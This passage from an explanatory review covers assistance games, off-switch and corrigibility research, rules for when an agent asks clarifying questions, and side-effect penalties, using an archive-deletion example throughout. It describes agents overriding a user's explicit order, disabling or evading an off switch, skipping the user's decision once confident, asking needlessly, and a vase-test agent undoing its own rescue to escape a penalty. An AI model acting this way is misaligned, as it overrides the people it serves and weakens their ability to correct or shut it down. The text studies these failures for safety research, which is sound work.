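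Some of the assistant's behaviour fits Shah and colleagues' argument. It dug out foundations early, which requires little knowledge of the plan. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. But it could only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so it couldn't ask a question in words. The penalty for a misplaced block was 1 point, and removing the block took one action. The experiment is therefore good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous range of goals, but it gives much less evidence about an agent that must stop and ask before a loss of 200.

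### Guarantees over many rounds

AssistanceZero trains against a model of human behaviour and comes with no proof that its results are near the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient algorithms with such a proof. In the paper's version of an assistance game, a human and an assistant play the same short game T times. In each round, the human sees the current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round, but not in response to how the two have played.

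The difficulty is that the human's actions have no agreed meaning at the start, so the human and the assistant must develop a code while also earning rewards. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, they have 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies to choose from. The researchers showed that this choice has diminishing returns, which makes a good approximate solution quick to find. They also found that the human should change strategy rarely, while the assistant should adapt quickly.

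The measure of success is assistance regret, which is a fraction α of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight, minus the reward the players actually received. For α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, total regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players share a code for translating sequences of human actions into assistant strategies, the bound improves to √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 under the first bound and 0.01 under the second. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 0.63 in every such game.

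For decisions like the archive, the guarantee is weak. If the payoffs of −200 and +10 are rescaled to 0 and 1, always making the right choice is worth about 0.995. Sixty-three per cent of that is 0.629, or −68 on the original scale. An assistant could therefore meet the guarantee and still do far worse than one that never deletes anything. This is only a floor for the worst case, but it shows that a guarantee suited to many small rewards may offer little protection against a rare large loss. In the model, the assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas a user may not miss a deleted archive for years.

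### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In both the CIRL and off-switch games, the agent no longer has a reason to let the person overrule it once it believes it has learned everything the person could tell it. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, the title of an undated page on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own results, the incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks to zero as the agent's uncertainty does, and an agent that is certain what the person wants should defer only if the person never makes mistakes. Suppose the assistant believes there is only a 0.1 per cent chance that the user wants the archive. Letting the user decide can then prevent an expected loss of at most 0.001 × 200 = 0.2. If the user mistakenly refuses one welcome deletion in ten, offering the choice loses about 1.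 The assistant therefore calculates that it does better to delete the archive without giving the user a chance to object, even if asking has no other downside.

The off-switch game also assumes that the person's choice is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself. An assistant that could read the user's email might settle the archive question without asking.

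One reply is that nothing is wrong with this if the agent's confidence is justified, because an assistant that knows what its user wants doesn't need to ask. A designer could try to keep the agent permanently uncertain, but that would make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less certain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that assumed a 10 per cent chance that the user wanted any given file would ask about every temporary file on the disk.

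A better reply is that the agent should rarely expect to finish learning. The original CIRL model treats θ as fixed, but people's wishes change, and an assistant that allows for this will know that an answer from January may be out of date by March. People also know facts that the agent doesn't, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that without such a fact, even a robot that knew someone's preferences perfectly could make a disastrous choice. Both are good reasons for an agent to remain uncertain, but neither helps if the agent is confident and wrong.

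### When the order and the inference disagree

An agent that learns from people's instructions may come to disagree with some of those instructions. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders, but one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then acts on that estimate, can correct for the person's mistakes. They proved that, if the robot's model is right, the best policy never has a lower expected reward than obedience, and that it means always obeying only if the person is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were in the person's interest.

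The archive example shows why this is uncomfortable. Suppose the assistant initially puts the chance that the user wants the archive at 0.1 per cent, and assumes that one answer in ten is mistaken. It asks, and the user says to keep the archive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants it rises to only 0.9 per cent, still below the 5 per cent at which deletion breaks even. The assistant would therefore delete an archive it had just been told to keep, for an average gain of about 8 by its own estimate.

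If those figures are right, overriding the user is the better policy. But if the true initial chance was 10 per cent, the chance after a "no" is 50 per cent, and deletion has an expected value of −95. Wrongly deleting the archive does far more harm than wrongly keeping it. A designer could therefore let the assistant question an order to delete but require it to follow any order to hold back.

In Milli and colleagues' simulations, leaving out features that the person cared about was a more dangerous modelling error than including irrelevant ones. A robot that considered irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model left out relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. For example, suppose an assistant's model covers disk space and recent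 use, but not a legal duty to keep records. The assistant cannot make sense of an order to keep a large archive that nobody opens, so it may dismiss the order as a mistake. More data does not fix this. Hadfield-Menell reports in his thesis that a robot with an incomplete model keeps taking inferior actions with positive probability indefinitely.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot test its model during a trial period in which it obeys every order. The robot checks how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence about the person. With an adequate model and their recommended method of estimation, it should nearly always have followed the order. If it often would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when its model was missing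 features, and equally well when no features were missing. The researchers conclude that, for now, designers should build robots that err on the side of obedience.

### When the model itself is wrong

A trial period can catch only the errors that show up in the agent's predictions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that fails to distinguish a good action from a bad one. During the trial, the person always chooses the good action, and the system passes because, as far as it can tell, it predicts every choice correctly. It then takes over and performs the bad action every time. An assistant that records both "move to a recoverable folder" and "delete permanently" as "remove" could make this mistake.

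Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10 per cent of games, a sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, so it prefers that action whatever θ is and whatever the human orders. In half of those games θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, and the other games can contribute at most 1.9, so the human loses on average.

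Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects no benefit from stopping. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, for an average of 0.9. But the losses return if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give that order. Carey also considers giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received for continuing. In the simplest version, the human can gain overall if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the robot's reward, but not if avoiding it raises that reward even trivially.

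An equivalent sign error in the archive example would make deleting a wanted archive look worth +200. The assistant would then delete it whatever the user said, so it would calculate that asking was worth nothing. Carey says that a mistaken prior can cause the same trouble. In the simplest case, the assistant gives zero probability to the user wanting the archive, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero after any answer. Either error makes it necessary to ask but also makes asking look worthless to the assistant.

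Carey objects to relying on uncertainty alone. The theorems about deference assume that the agent has the right beliefs about what the person might want, but people most need an off switch when something in the agent has gone wrong. He proposes a small shutdown module, simple enough for its programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. He thinks such a system could feasibly be described within CIRL. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or evade the module. For the archive, the module might be a lock that blocks permanent deletion until the user confirms it. The lock would protect the archive only if the assistant could not free the same space by overwriting the files.

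## How an agent chooses what to ask

An assistant asked to clear a full disk can have dozens of questions, such as which folders the user still needs and how they would like the results presented. Users have limited patience for requests, so the assistant has to rank its questions and recognize when none is worth asking. Researchers have mainly used three rules for choosing a question: pick the one that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty, the one whose benefit most exceeds the burden of asking, or the one that would most reduce the agent's worst-case regret.

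### Three rules that disagree

Suppose the assistant will finish by sending the user a report of what it has deleted. The user is equally likely to want the report sorted by date or by size. The right order is worth 1 and the wrong order 0. The assistant could ask about the report, the archive or both.

Under the information-gain rule, the agent measures its uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The general formula is

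H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over everything the person might want. For each question, the agent calculates how far the answer would lower H on average. It asks the question with the largest drop, updates its probabilities, and repeats until H falls below a threshold. A truthful answer about the report removes 1 bit. An answer about the archive removes only 0.47 bits, because the assistant was already fairly confident, so it asks about the report first.

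Under the value-of-information rule, the agent subtracts a penalty for asking each question from that question's value of information. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive. Knowing the right order for the report raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5, whereas knowing about the archive is worth 9. If the penalty is 1 per question, the assistant asks about the archive but sorts the report without asking.

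The minimax-regret rule doesn't use probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have. The agent finds the largest regret each option could bring, picks the option with the smallest one, and asks the question that would lower it most. Deleting the archive could bring a regret of 200 and keeping it a regret of 10, so an assistant that can't ask will keep it. A truthful answer lowers the largest regret from 10 to 0. For the report, an answer lowers it only from 1 to 0, so the assistant asks about the archive first.

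The last two rules give the same result here but different results when a large loss is very unlikely. For example, a second folder might have the same payoffs as the archive but only a 0.1 per cent chance that the user wants it.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value of information | Worst-case regret removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the report go by date or by size? | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Do you want the archive? | 0.47 bits | 9 | 10 |
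| Do you want the second folder? | 0.01 bits | 0.2 | 10 |

An assistant that goes by expected value deletes the second folder without asking, because asking would lose more than the answer is expected to gain. One that goes by regret treats the two folders as equally urgent. Which rule is better depends on how far the designer trusts the 0.1 per cent figure. If it is right, asking about a thousand such folders loses 1,000 units to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the true chance is 10 per cent, each deletion made without asking has an expected value of −11.

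Agents usually apply these rules one question at a time, which can mislead them when several answers matter only in combination. Suppose the archive has two owners, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of wanting it. If one says no, the other is still 30 per cent likely to want it, far above the break-even point of about 5 per cent. The assistant would therefore keep the archive whatever the first owner said, so the first question is worth nothing on its own. But both owners will say no 49 per cent of the time, so a plan to ask the second whenever the first says no is worth 4.9 before subtracting the burden of asking and 3.2 after. To find this plan, an agent must look at least two questions ahead, which takes far more computation.

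### Learning only the rewards that matter

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies the regret rule to sequences of decisions. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes such a problem by its states, the actions available, the probability of each next state, and the reward for taking each action in each state. In the paper's version, the agent knows all of these except the rewards, for which it has only upper and lower bounds.

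Write r for a possible set of rewards, and f and g for policies, each represented by how often it takes each action in each state. The value of policy f is then r·f, and the agent chooses the policy that solves

min_f max_r max_g (r·g − r·f)

The two maximisations describe an imaginary adversary who picks the rewards and the rival policy that make f look as bad as possible. The agent picks the f that looks least bad in this worst case.

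The agent asks each time whether one particular reward is at least the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the gap between them. The simplest strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest gap. Regan and Boutilier prefer to multiply each gap by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's would collect that reward, then ask about the reward with the largest product. The product is zero for a reward that neither policy would ever collect, however uncertain that reward is.

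The comparison used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. With the weighted strategy, the agent found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions on average and brought its worst-case regret to zero in fewer than 100. It still knew little about most of the rewards, and the total width of the bounds was 67.8 per cent of its original value, compared with 15.6 per cent when the agent always asked about the widest gap. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, the agent asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action before regret fell almost to zero.

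An agent can act well without knowing most of what a person wants, if it asks about the right part. The simulated users always answered truthfully, but real people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences. Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing each question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

### Asking permission for side effects

Most users would find it easier to say whether an assistant may touch a folder than to assign a number to the harm of losing it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, built a method that asks users for this kind of permission. Their agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change (free), those it must not change (locked) and those it doesn't know whether it may change (unknown). It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission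 to change it.

In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. On two other routes, the robot moves a box and opens a door. On the slowest, it walks around the boxes and only opens the door. The robot doesn't know whether the user would mind any of these changes.

The robot first finds out which features could affect its choice of route. It plans as though every unknown feature were free to change, and finds that the best route dirties the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, which adds the first box and the door to the list of relevant features. Locking further combinations adds the second box and then nothing new. A third box and another door are not part of the best plan under any set of answers, so the robot has no reason to ask about them. Zhang and colleagues prove that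 this procedure finds every plan that could be best under some set of permissions. It can also skip many combinations, in this case 11 out of 16.

The robot may then interrupt the user once to ask about up to k features. For each possible query, it calculates the most by which another query of the same size could beat it, given the worst case for which features are really free. It sends the query for which this gap is smallest. In 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm always found as good a query as an exhaustive search did, in much less time. A greedy method did nearly as well when k was small but fell behind as k grew. Choosing carefully mattered most when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features.

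One variation shows how reversibility changes what is worth asking. The robot doesn't know whether it can leave the door open or has to close it afterwards. The greedy method uses one of its two questions to find out. Closing the door takes only one extra step, so it is better to leave that unsettled and ask about the carpet, which the robot can't clean.

In that version, the robot already has one safe route and asks in order to find a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, dealt with the harder case in which it has no safe plan at first. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely. It aims to get there with as few questions as possible:

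1. List the plans that could be best under some set of permissions, with the unknown features each would change.
2. From these, work out the blocking sets. If every feature in a blocking set is locked, no plan is safe, but freeing any one of them makes some plan safe.
3. Score each unknown feature by adding two products: the chance that it is free times the share of blocking sets that contain it, and the chance that it is locked times the share of plans that would change it.
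4. Ask about the feature with the highest score. If it is free, cross off the blocking sets that contain it. If it is locked, cross off the plans that would change it.
5. Repeat until one list is empty. With no blocking sets left, the robot has a safe plan. With no plans left, it has proved that there isn't one.

Suppose an assistant has two plans for freeing enough space. Both begin with restarting the server, after which the assistant deletes either the archive or some old backups. There is a 50 per cent chance that the user will allow the restart, and a 60 per cent chance for each deletion. The blocking sets are the restart alone and the two deletions together. The restart scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, because a refusal would rule out both plans, while each deletion scores 0.5. If the assistant asks about the restart first, it needs 1.7 questions on average. If it starts with a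 deletion because the user is more likely to allow it, it needs 2.24. The figures come from an example by Zhang and colleagues in which two routes share one obstacle.

The scoring method can lead to unnecessary questions when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the restart has a 90 per cent chance of approval and each deletion only 10 per cent, the assistant still asks about the restart first and needs 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the deletions first would usually end the questioning sooner, after two refusals. Zhang and colleagues' second method estimates how many questions will remain after each answer, taking into account the chance that a safe plan exists. With this method, the assistant asks about the deletions first and needs 2.09 questions on average.

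In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods asked close to the smallest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, calculating the best question exactly took about 41 seconds per question, and both methods were far faster. In a larger grid with 40 carpets, the second method came closest to matching a planner that already knew the answers.

These robots stay safe even when they choose poor questions. A poor question wastes the user's time or leads to a slower route, but the robot still changes only what it has permission to change. This is an advantage over the value-of-information rule, under which an agent with a wrong probability may delete something without asking. However, the guarantee depends on the list of features. If the list includes the archive but not the monthly report that uses it, the user may approve the deletion without learning that the report will break. The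 method also treats permission as all or nothing, so the robot takes as much care over a carpet as over something irreplaceable.

### Questions that separate the leading plans

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) covers the case where the agent does have probabilities for how much the person values each outcome. One example is a robot that collects food for someone and has only four moves. It could ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. But in both of the plans that might be best, the robot collects the cherry and leaves the pear, so the plans differ only in whether it collects the apple or the corn. It can choose between them by asking for ratings of just the apple and the corn, while an agent trying to learn every preference equally well would need all four ratings.

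The agent draws several possible reward functions from its current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. From these policies, it picks the two, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in value, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain. It then asks the question expected to reveal the most about that difference. After each answer, it updates its beliefs and repeats the process.

This is still a form of information gain, but about a difference in payoff. In the main version, beliefs about payoffs follow a normal distribution, so uncertainty grows with the size of the stakes. The standard deviation of the difference in payoff is 63 between deleting and keeping the archive, and 1 between the two ways of sorting the report, so this measure correctly puts the archive question first.

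Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, regret was 2.4 for one robot and 2.2 for the other. Regret was 13.3 and 17.2 when questions were chosen by information gain about the rewards as a whole, slightly worse than when they were chosen at random. The method also did better on average across a set of standard movement tasks, although random questions did better in a few.

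This method asks fewer questions, but it has two drawbacks. A corridor run took about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. The agent also learns only what its current task requires, so a robot that never asked about pears will have no information about them when the next task involves them. An assistant that works for the same person for years might benefit from some questions that this method would skip.

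### Language models that calculate before asking

The methods described so far start from a list of states, features or rewards. A request in ordinary language has no such list, so an assistant built on a language model has to generate its own guesses about what the person might mean. Usually, the model keeps asking questions until its confidence in one guess passes a threshold of, say, 90 per cent. This rule doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. An assistant following it would delete the archive without asking if it were 90 per cent sure that was the request, but would ask how to sort the report if it were less sure.

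*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) has the model carry out the value-of-information calculation. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and considers a small set of multiple-choice or yes-no questions. For each possible answer, it estimates how likely the user is to give it and how that answer would change its probabilities. It then follows the rule, applying a fixed penalty to each question.

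They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three kinds of task. One was a pair of guessing games, in which the model identified an animal for a reward of 1 or diagnosed a disease for a reward of 10. The others were recommending a flight to someone with known past choices, and shopping online from a request with missing details. The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model judge for itself when to ask, or use a confidence threshold. The method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning of its own. In the guessing games, Gemini's scores depended on the cost of a question as follows:

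| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

The rule should never do worse on average than acting at once, so a negative score in the last row means that the model overestimated the value of the answers and asked too much. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals, which may be part of the reason. They supplied the questions in advance, so the experiment tested how well a model decides when to ask, but not whether it can think of a good question.

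*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) presented a more general method, REVOIR. The model writes out several interpretations of the request in plain language and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It drafts possible questions and simulates the user's answers. It then compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and counts any correction the user might make afterwards as part of the value of acting.

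One test used 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as a query whose correct answer depends on the period it refers to. A second language model played the user. The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that chose clarifying questions by information gain and another that used an uncertainty threshold. With GPT-5.4-mini, both alternatives gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. This is direct evidence that the difference between the rules matters for language models.

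In a variant of the same test, the user could correct a wrong answer. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its first answer was final, because it often answered at once and let the user object. Every other method needed more in this variant. This fits the earlier result that a truthful answer about the archive is worth 9 when deletion is permanent but only 0.5 when restoring the archive is easy. An agent that calculates the value of its questions will ask less when mistakes are easy to fix, without a separate instruction to do so.

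The second test, ADAPT, simulated cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of preferences for users it had seen in those examples and 56.0 per cent for new ones. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR scored 51.5 and 49.5 per cent, about the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions. Much of its lead over the assistant that always asked therefore seems to come from knowing what other users wanted. Around half of the preferences still went unmet. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss cases like the archive with two owners.

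### Where models ask needlessly and where they fail to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested language models that decided when to ask without an explicit calculation. These models asked very little and gave worse answers as a result. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason didn't help. Above the "low" reasoning setting, it asked hardly any questions, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models spent the extra effort composing a better answer to the request as they had understood it.

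*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, found the opposite fault. It gave models problems in allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching pairs. Each problem had one potential obstacle: a missing preference, an unspecified group objective, or constraints that might be impossible to satisfy. The model should act if some action was acceptable under every possibility. It should ask if each possibility allowed a solution but no single action suited them all. If the constraints left no solution, it should propose the least disruptive permitted change to them, because no answer about preferences would help.

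The problems came in matched pairs. Both problems in a pair had the same kind of obstacle, but it blocked action in only one. For example, a group might not have said which of two qualities it values more in an apartment. If the same apartment is best either way, the model doesn't need to know. A model that asks whenever something is missing gets only one problem in such a pair right.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose correctly on 92.57 per cent of 4,320 problems and got both problems right in 85.56 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should simply have acted. It failed on 14 per cent of those problems, but on less than 1 per cent of the ones that called for a question or a change of constraints. Claude-5-Sonnet also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on problems where it should have acted.

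The two findings may be compatible. In Li and colleagues' problems, the gap is obvious and asking is one of the listed responses, which may make a model more likely to ask. The ambiguous questions don't signal that anything is missing, so a model may settle on one reading without ever detecting another. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is a conjecture. A further problem is whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar or irreversible situation as a reason to ask.

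The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On a separate set of pairs with similar surface features, Li and colleagues added an explicit description of what each type of response had to contain. Astra's success on both members of a pair rose from 76.67 to 98.33 per cent. Its answers had already been in a readable format, so the added description seems to have changed its decisions. A model's tendency to ask needlessly therefore depends partly on how the task is framed, and a designer may be able to correct much of it with little effort.

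The benchmark leaves out stakes and probabilities. It requires an assistant to ask how to sort the report, because neither order suits both possible users, even though the answer is worth less than the time it takes the user to reply. Its rule for when to act is sound, since the value of information is zero when one action is best under every possibility, but its rule for when to ask is too broad when questions take up someone's time.

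### Preferences are not permissions

All three rules treat an answer as evidence about what the person wants. With some questions, the agent is also asking for permission to act, which evidence alone can't supply. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help without waiting for an instruction, separates permission from evidence. The agent it describes has probabilities for the user's goals, needs and willingness to be interrupted. It also has a separate permission ledger, which records which actions the user has authorised, on what objects, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, can change the ledger.

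Suppose the user says they never open their old files. This might reduce the chance that they want the archive from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the value-of-information rule would then favour deleting it without asking. But in Tang and colleagues' framework, the assistant still has no authority to delete the archive, because the remark doesn't change the ledger.

The framework also lets the agent choose at each moment whether to stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the user is free to reject, such as a list of folders that look safe to remove. Staying silent has option value because the agent can keep observing and may find a better time to speak. An assistant that notices the archive during the user's meeting could add it to such a list and bring it up when the meeting ends.

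## The case for keeping actions reversible

An agent can ask only about things that it or its designers have thought of. Suppose an assistant is about to delete an archive that a monthly report depends on. If the assistant doesn't know about the report, it won't ask about it, and a user who has forgotten the report won't mention it. But if the assistant moves the archive to a folder from which the user can restore it, the unforeseen mistake does little harm.

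*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a very general argument for keeping actions reversible. It treats agent design as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the agent pursues it. The designers then see what went wrong and correct the function. A correction comes too late only if the agent has already destroyed something that the corrected goal requires. Such damage usually hinders many other goals too, just as breaking a factory machine prevents it from making any of its possible products. An agent that keeps many arbitrary goals within reach will therefore probably keep the right one within reach, without knowing what it is.

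Keeping options open may protect against errors that asking can't. In Carey's example of a mistaken prior, an assistant that assigns zero probability to the user wanting the archive places no value on the user's answer. A penalty for losing options could still stop it from deleting the archive, because the penalty's size need not depend on that probability.

### Measuring lost options

To apply the idea, an agent needs a number for how much an action closes off. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

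r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far sₜ₊₁ departs from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible steps, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds an agent would save by knocking over a vase as it crosses a room, but not the reward for making the omelette.

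Their measure starts from reachability, R(x; y), which is the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γᵣ is a discount factor. A state that the agent can reach quickly scores close to 1, and one it can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

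Suppose the archive can be on the disk, in a recoverable folder, or gone. Each move takes one step, and γᵣ is 0.9. From "on the disk", the three states have reachabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Moving the archive to the folder changes these to 0.9, 1 and 0.9, for a penalty of about 0.03. Deleting it changes them to 0, 0 and 1, for a penalty of about 0.63. If deleting is worth 10 to the task and moving it to the folder is worth 9 because the folder is on slower storage, the assistant will choose the folder at any β between about 1.7 and 270. The calculation doesn't use the 10 per cent chance that the user wants the archive or the loss of 200.

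Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. Even the push to the right is strictly irreversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives both moves the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability gives the corner push a larger penalty, because that push makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so the agent took the longer route.

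Turner and colleagues' alternative, attainable utility preservation (AUP), counts goals instead of states. Let Q_R(s, a) be the most reward, by the standard of reward function R, that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ mean doing nothing, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can simply assign random numbers to states. Then:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|

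SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Dividing by SCALE expresses the change as a share of everything the agent could otherwise have achieved, and λ sets the weight of that share. In the tests, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the run. Ending the run put all the auxiliary goals out of reach, so finishing was worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

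Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds in which the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would break it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
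| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, counting only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the crate test, five random reward functions were enough to make a simpler version of the AUP agent take the longer route. Turner and colleagues point out that if goals were unrelated, one would expect to draw an enormous number before finding one that happened to protect the crate. This supports the claim that preserving arbitrary goals tends to preserve the right one. But in a grid this small, the crate's position is a large part of the state, so almost any random goal depends on it. One archive is a tiny part of a company's computer system, so a handful of random goals might not depend on it.

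The vase and pallet tests show how much an agent's behavior depends on the baseline. Relative reachability failed the vase test because it compared the present state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so saving it incurred a penalty. The agent collected its reward for rescuing the vase, then put it back on the belt to end the penalty. Likewise, an assistant told to save a file from automatic deletion might save it, report success and then let the deletion go ahead. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to prevent any change. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a belt before a hungry customer could eat it.

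Both groups avoid these faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This comparison fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

### When the agent learns the goal later

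Neither measure comes with a principled way to set β or λ. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) approaches this problem through a variant of the assistance game in which the assistant learns the true goal after a delay. At first the assistant has only a probability distribution over reward functions, and it cannot ask questions or learn from what the person does. At each step, the person reveals the whole true reward function with a fixed probability p, and the assistant pursues it from then on. Until then, the assistant is like a taxi driver without a passenger, who does well to wait near many likely customers.

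They prove that, until the reveal, the best policy is the one that maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ in place of γ. The averages run over the reward functions that the assistant considers possible, and V*_R(s) is the most that an agent who knew R could obtain starting from s. The first term is the value of being in a state while ignorant. The second is the value of being there when the truth arrives. The discount factor is lower because the policy for acting in ignorance still applies at the next step only with probability 1 − p.

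If there is a 2 per cent chance that the user wants the archive, deleting it without asking has an expected value of 5.8. The same payoffs can be spread over time, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day. A deleted archive then yields 0.1 a day if the user didn't want it and −2 a day if they did, for discounted totals of 10 and −200.

| State | E[R(s)] | E[V*_R(s)] |
|---|---|---|
| Archive deleted | 0.058 | 5.8 |
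| Archive kept | 0 | 9.7 |

The value of keeping the archive is 9.7 instead of 9.8 because the assistant deletes it a day after learning the truth. If p is 5 per cent, R′ is 0.49 for keeping the archive and 0.35 for deleting it. If p is 1 per cent, R′ is 0.10 for keeping it and 0.12 for deleting it. The two are equal when p is about 1.5 per cent, which means an average wait of 68 days to learn the truth. The assistant should keep the archive if it expects a shorter wait than that, and otherwise delete it.

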